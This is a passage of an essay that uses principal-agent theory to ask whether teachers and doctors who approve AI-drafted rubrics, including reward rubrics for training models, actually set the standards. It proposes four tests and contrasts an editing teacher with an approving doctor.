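Here $B$ is the value of the superior's favourite option, $E$ is the chance that the superior learns enough to pick it, and $e$ is the chance that the subordinate is informed. The number $\alpha$ measures how well their aims match, as the share of $B$ the superior can expect from the subordinate's favourite option. The last term, $g(E)$, is the disutility of the superior's effort.

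Suppose a reviewer has to approve a large batch of drafted rubrics. They study 20% of them well enough to insist on their own version and accept the drafts for the rest, which on average are worth 70% as much to them. If the model always has a draft to offer ($e = 1$), the average value is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.76 of the best possible, before counting the reviewer's time. The reviewer has formal authority over every rubric but real authority over only the 20% they studied well enough.

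If a better drafting model raises $\alpha$ to 0.95, the average rises to 0.96. But studying one more rubric now gains only 0.05 instead of 0.3, so a sensible reviewer will study fewer. Better drafts can therefore improve the results while reducing people's role in choosing them. The reviewer also needs a way to know that the drafts are really worth 95%. If nobody notices what the drafts omit, they will seem better than they are, and the reviewer will check less because of that mistake.

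Aghion and Tirole add that superiors lose real authority when they have too many subordinates or too little time. They mention the outside members of a thesis jury, who usually have to accept the thesis if they get involved only after it is finished. A reviewer who first sees a rubric the day before grading starts is in much the same position.

One part of the theory doesn't apply to language models. Human subordinates put less effort into proposals if their superior keeps overruling them, which gives the superior a reason to hold back. Without this effect, closer review of a model's rubrics takes only the reviewer's time.

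An editor can leave a line unchanged and still be in control. Aghion and Tirole distinguish rubber-stamping from the restraint of a superior who understands a proposal and lets a minor point go. One measure of real authority they suggest is how often superiors overrule subordinates, but they warn that subordinates may avoid making proposals they expect to be rejected. By this measure, Google's developers had plenty of real authority over what was on the page, since they changed 44 of 50 drafts. If the company then trained a model on their corrections, later drafts would need fewer changes, so the count would fall even though the developers were getting more of what they wanted.

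### Four tests

These two theories suggest four ways to check whether a person has set a standard. The most basic is to ask whether the rubric would have been different if the person had wanted something else. The editor whose ideal is 4, and who accepts any draft within 3 of it, would leave a draft at 5 unchanged. They would also leave it unchanged if their ideal were 6, since they would then accept anything from 3 to 9. They would change it only if their ideal were much further from the draft, such as 1.

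A school could test this by giving several teachers with similar aims different AI-generated draft rubrics for the same assignment. Final rubrics that resemble one another would suggest that the teachers' aims set the standard, whereas rubrics that still resemble their original drafts would suggest that the drafts did. The school could also give the same draft to teachers with different aims and see whether their final rubrics differ.

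Another test is whether the person can give a reason for each criterion and its weight. A person who can't explain why organisation counts as much as evidence has only accepted that weighting. Google's developers wrote down a reason for every edit, which is good evidence about what they changed but weaker evidence about the requirements they kept. People can also give reasons after the fact, like the lecturers in Bloxham and colleagues' study who used written criteria to justify grades they had already chosen. Specific questions make bluffing harder, such as which essay would wrongly get a high grade without this criterion.

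Feeling ownership of a text does not show that its editor set the standard for it. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (Baumler, Bao and colleagues, 2026), 81 people worked on texts in which personal style mattered to them, such as wedding vows or an apology. For some tasks they wrote alone. For others they listed the content, received a draft from an OpenAI model and edited it to sound like themselves. Their edits moved the drafts towards their own style, but by an automatic measure the edited texts were still closer in style to the model's writing than to what the same people wrote unaided. The participants nevertheless felt that the edited texts represented them as well as their unaided writing did.

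People may be better judges of their influence on a rubric than on style, because a list of criteria is easier to pin down. But their sense of influence can vary for other reasons too. *Human-AI Writing as Distributed Cognition* (2025), a review of research on writing with AI, cites an experiment in which suggestions of whole paragraphs improved people's writing but made them feel less ownership of it.

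Of the tests, approval alone is least able to meet the third, whether a person can notice what is missing. Gur-Arieh and colleagues call a related problem "loss of alternatives". Someone who asks a model what privacy means and gets one definition may never learn that others exist, such as control over information or freedom from surveillance. Similarly, someone shown a single rubric doesn't see the alternatives to it. A team could test whether editors notice omissions by removing an important criterion from a rubric that experts have agreed on and giving it to them as an ordinary draft. If editors restored the missing criterion in only 3 of 20 such drafts, their approval of other rubrics would be weak evidence that those rubrics were complete.

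Finally, the person must be able to revise the rubric after seeing how it grades work. People's criteria change as they grade (criteria drift), so even a careful editor can't foresee every requirement before grading begins. The right to revise is worth little unless someone shows the person graded work, gives them time to review it, and applies the new rubric to the old cases. When the rubric supplies a training reward, the person must see those results before the model learns the wrong behavior.

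A person can pass these tests for one criterion and fail them for the next, so the tests rarely produce one result for a whole rubric. The result also doesn't depend on how much of the text the person changed. If a teacher writes down five priorities before opening a generated rubric and finds exactly those five with sensible weights, they can accept it unchanged and still have set the criteria.

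### An editor and an approver

The history teacher who has spent three weeks on the reliability of sources is an example of an editor. Before opening the generator, the teacher notes that the essays should judge their sources. The draft rubric has four criteria (thesis, evidence, organisation and grammar) at 25% each. The teacher adds a criterion on sources at 30%, cuts grammar to 10%, and reduces the other three to 20% each. After grading five essays, the teacher sees that two students have called every source "biased" without letting that affect their argument. The teacher rewrites the criterion to require that students' judgments of their sources affect their argument, then regrades the five essays.

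An approver might be a doctor with one week to accept or reject 300 drafted rubrics for training a medical model. At 7.5 items each, the average in Gunjal and colleagues' collection, the rubrics would contain 2,250 criteria. Reviewing them at two minutes per rubric would take ten hours. If the doctor rejected a rubric, the team would score answers to its question with a general list covering only correctness, clarity and politeness.

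The batch includes the cough rubric, and the doctor notices that it doesn't reward asking about smoking. The doctor accepts it anyway, because rejecting it would also mean losing the specific warning signs. The doctor rejects another rubric because it gives points for recommending leftover antibiotics.

| Test | History teacher | Doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Would different wishes have changed the rubric? | Yes for sources and grammar; perhaps not for the rest | Only if the draft became worse than the general list |
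| Can they give reasons? | For sources and grammar, but not for giving organisation as much weight as evidence | For the warning signs, but not for every weight in 300 rubrics |
| Can they notice omissions? | Yes for sources, thanks to the earlier note | Yes in this case, but they can't add the criterion |
| Can they revise after seeing results? | Yes, and they did | No, because they never see the trained model's answers |

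The teacher set the most important part of the standard and accepted the rest from the model. The doctor mainly set an outer limit, which was valuable because it kept a dangerous rubric out of training. Within that limit, the drafting model determined which questions a good answer should include. If the company advertised its rubrics as "approved by a doctor", that would be true, but many patients would think a doctor had decided what the answers should contain.

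The doctor spotted the omission in two minutes, so expertise isn't the problem. If the form had a box for comments and the team had to act on them, the same doctor would be close to an editor. The comparison with a minister is strongest here. A good minister sends a bill back with objections, asks the staff what they left out, and can have the law amended if it works badly. A minister who only signs has the same formal authority but much less claim to have set the policy.

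### The case for borrowing a standard

People have always borrowed rubrics, so it may seem unfair to hold AI drafts to a new test. The teachers in the MagicSchool workshop said they rarely wrote rubrics from scratch, and nobody faults a teacher for using an exam board's rubric. Baumler and colleagues found the same argument in an online discussion of wedding vows, where some people saw no difference between adapting an AI draft and adapting sample vows.

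The argument is stronger if the draft is better than what the person would have written. A new teacher may know they want clear, well-supported essays but not how to describe four levels of support, so a good draft could serve that aim better than the teacher's own attempt. This fits Aghion and Tirole's theory, in which a superior who knows little does well to accept a proposal from someone better informed with similar aims.

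Much of this is right and is a good reason to use drafted rubrics, but it doesn't show that approving a rubric amounts to setting the standard. A teacher who adopts an exam board's rubric leaves the standard to the exam board, and usually everyone knows it. The comparison shows that people can responsibly use a standard they didn't set.

A borrowed rubric differs from a generated one in some practical ways. Teachers can object to an exam board's criteria, as they can to official standards, and a teacher who collects rubrics from three colleagues will see where they disagree. Gur-Arieh and colleagues warn that many systems built on the same few models may all give a contested word the same meaning, so that its other meanings gradually disappear. Baumler and colleagues saw something similar on a small scale. People's edited texts were closer in style to other people's edited texts than to their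 own unaided writing.

A shared standard can also spread because nobody looked at it closely. This year's generated rubric may become next year's department template, and a new teacher may borrow it from a colleague without knowing that the criteria came from a model.

Copyright law distinguishes borrowing ideas from incorporating text, but this distinction is less useful for standards of good work, because the ideas matter more than the wording. Barnes & Thornburg's *Copyright Office Says AI-Generated Works Based on Text Prompts Are Not Protected* (2025) explains that someone who uses AI to outline a book keeps full protection for the finished work if they refer to the output without incorporating it. A teacher could likewise read a generated rubric for ideas and then write their own. But if the new rubric has the same four criteria in different words, the generated one may still have determined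 what the class gets graded on.

The claim that a drafted rubric may serve people's aims better than their own is harder to answer, but they can sometimes test it. A teacher who wants students to pass an outside exam can compare the results of classes that used different rubrics. A medical team that has agreed on what patients need can compare the answers that different rubrics produce. If the drafted rubric does better, it deserves to be used regardless of who wrote it.

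People work out what they value partly by writing and arguing about the criteria, so they often don't have a finished aim to measure a draft against. Gur-Arieh and colleagues cite the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's example of American law schools. Before rankings became dominant, applicants typically read about the schools' missions, visited campuses and formed their own idea of what they wanted from a legal education. Once a ranking was available, they could use it without working out what they wanted. An applicant might get into a "better" school this way and never find out that they would have preferred a different kind.

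The same could happen to a history department that accepts good generated rubrics for several years. Its teachers might be satisfied with the rubrics partly because they learned what to look for by using them. Their satisfaction would then be weak evidence that the rubrics serve aims the teachers hold independently.

Teachers still don't need to write every line themselves. Romer and Rosenthal accept that letting one party control the proposals reduces the effort of deciding, which matters to a teacher with thirty essays to grade. The teacher could write down the one or two most important criteria before using the generator, then keep them fixed while the model drafts the rest, much as AMARIS protects its anchor criteria from revision. For the essays on the First World War, one line about judging sources might be enough.
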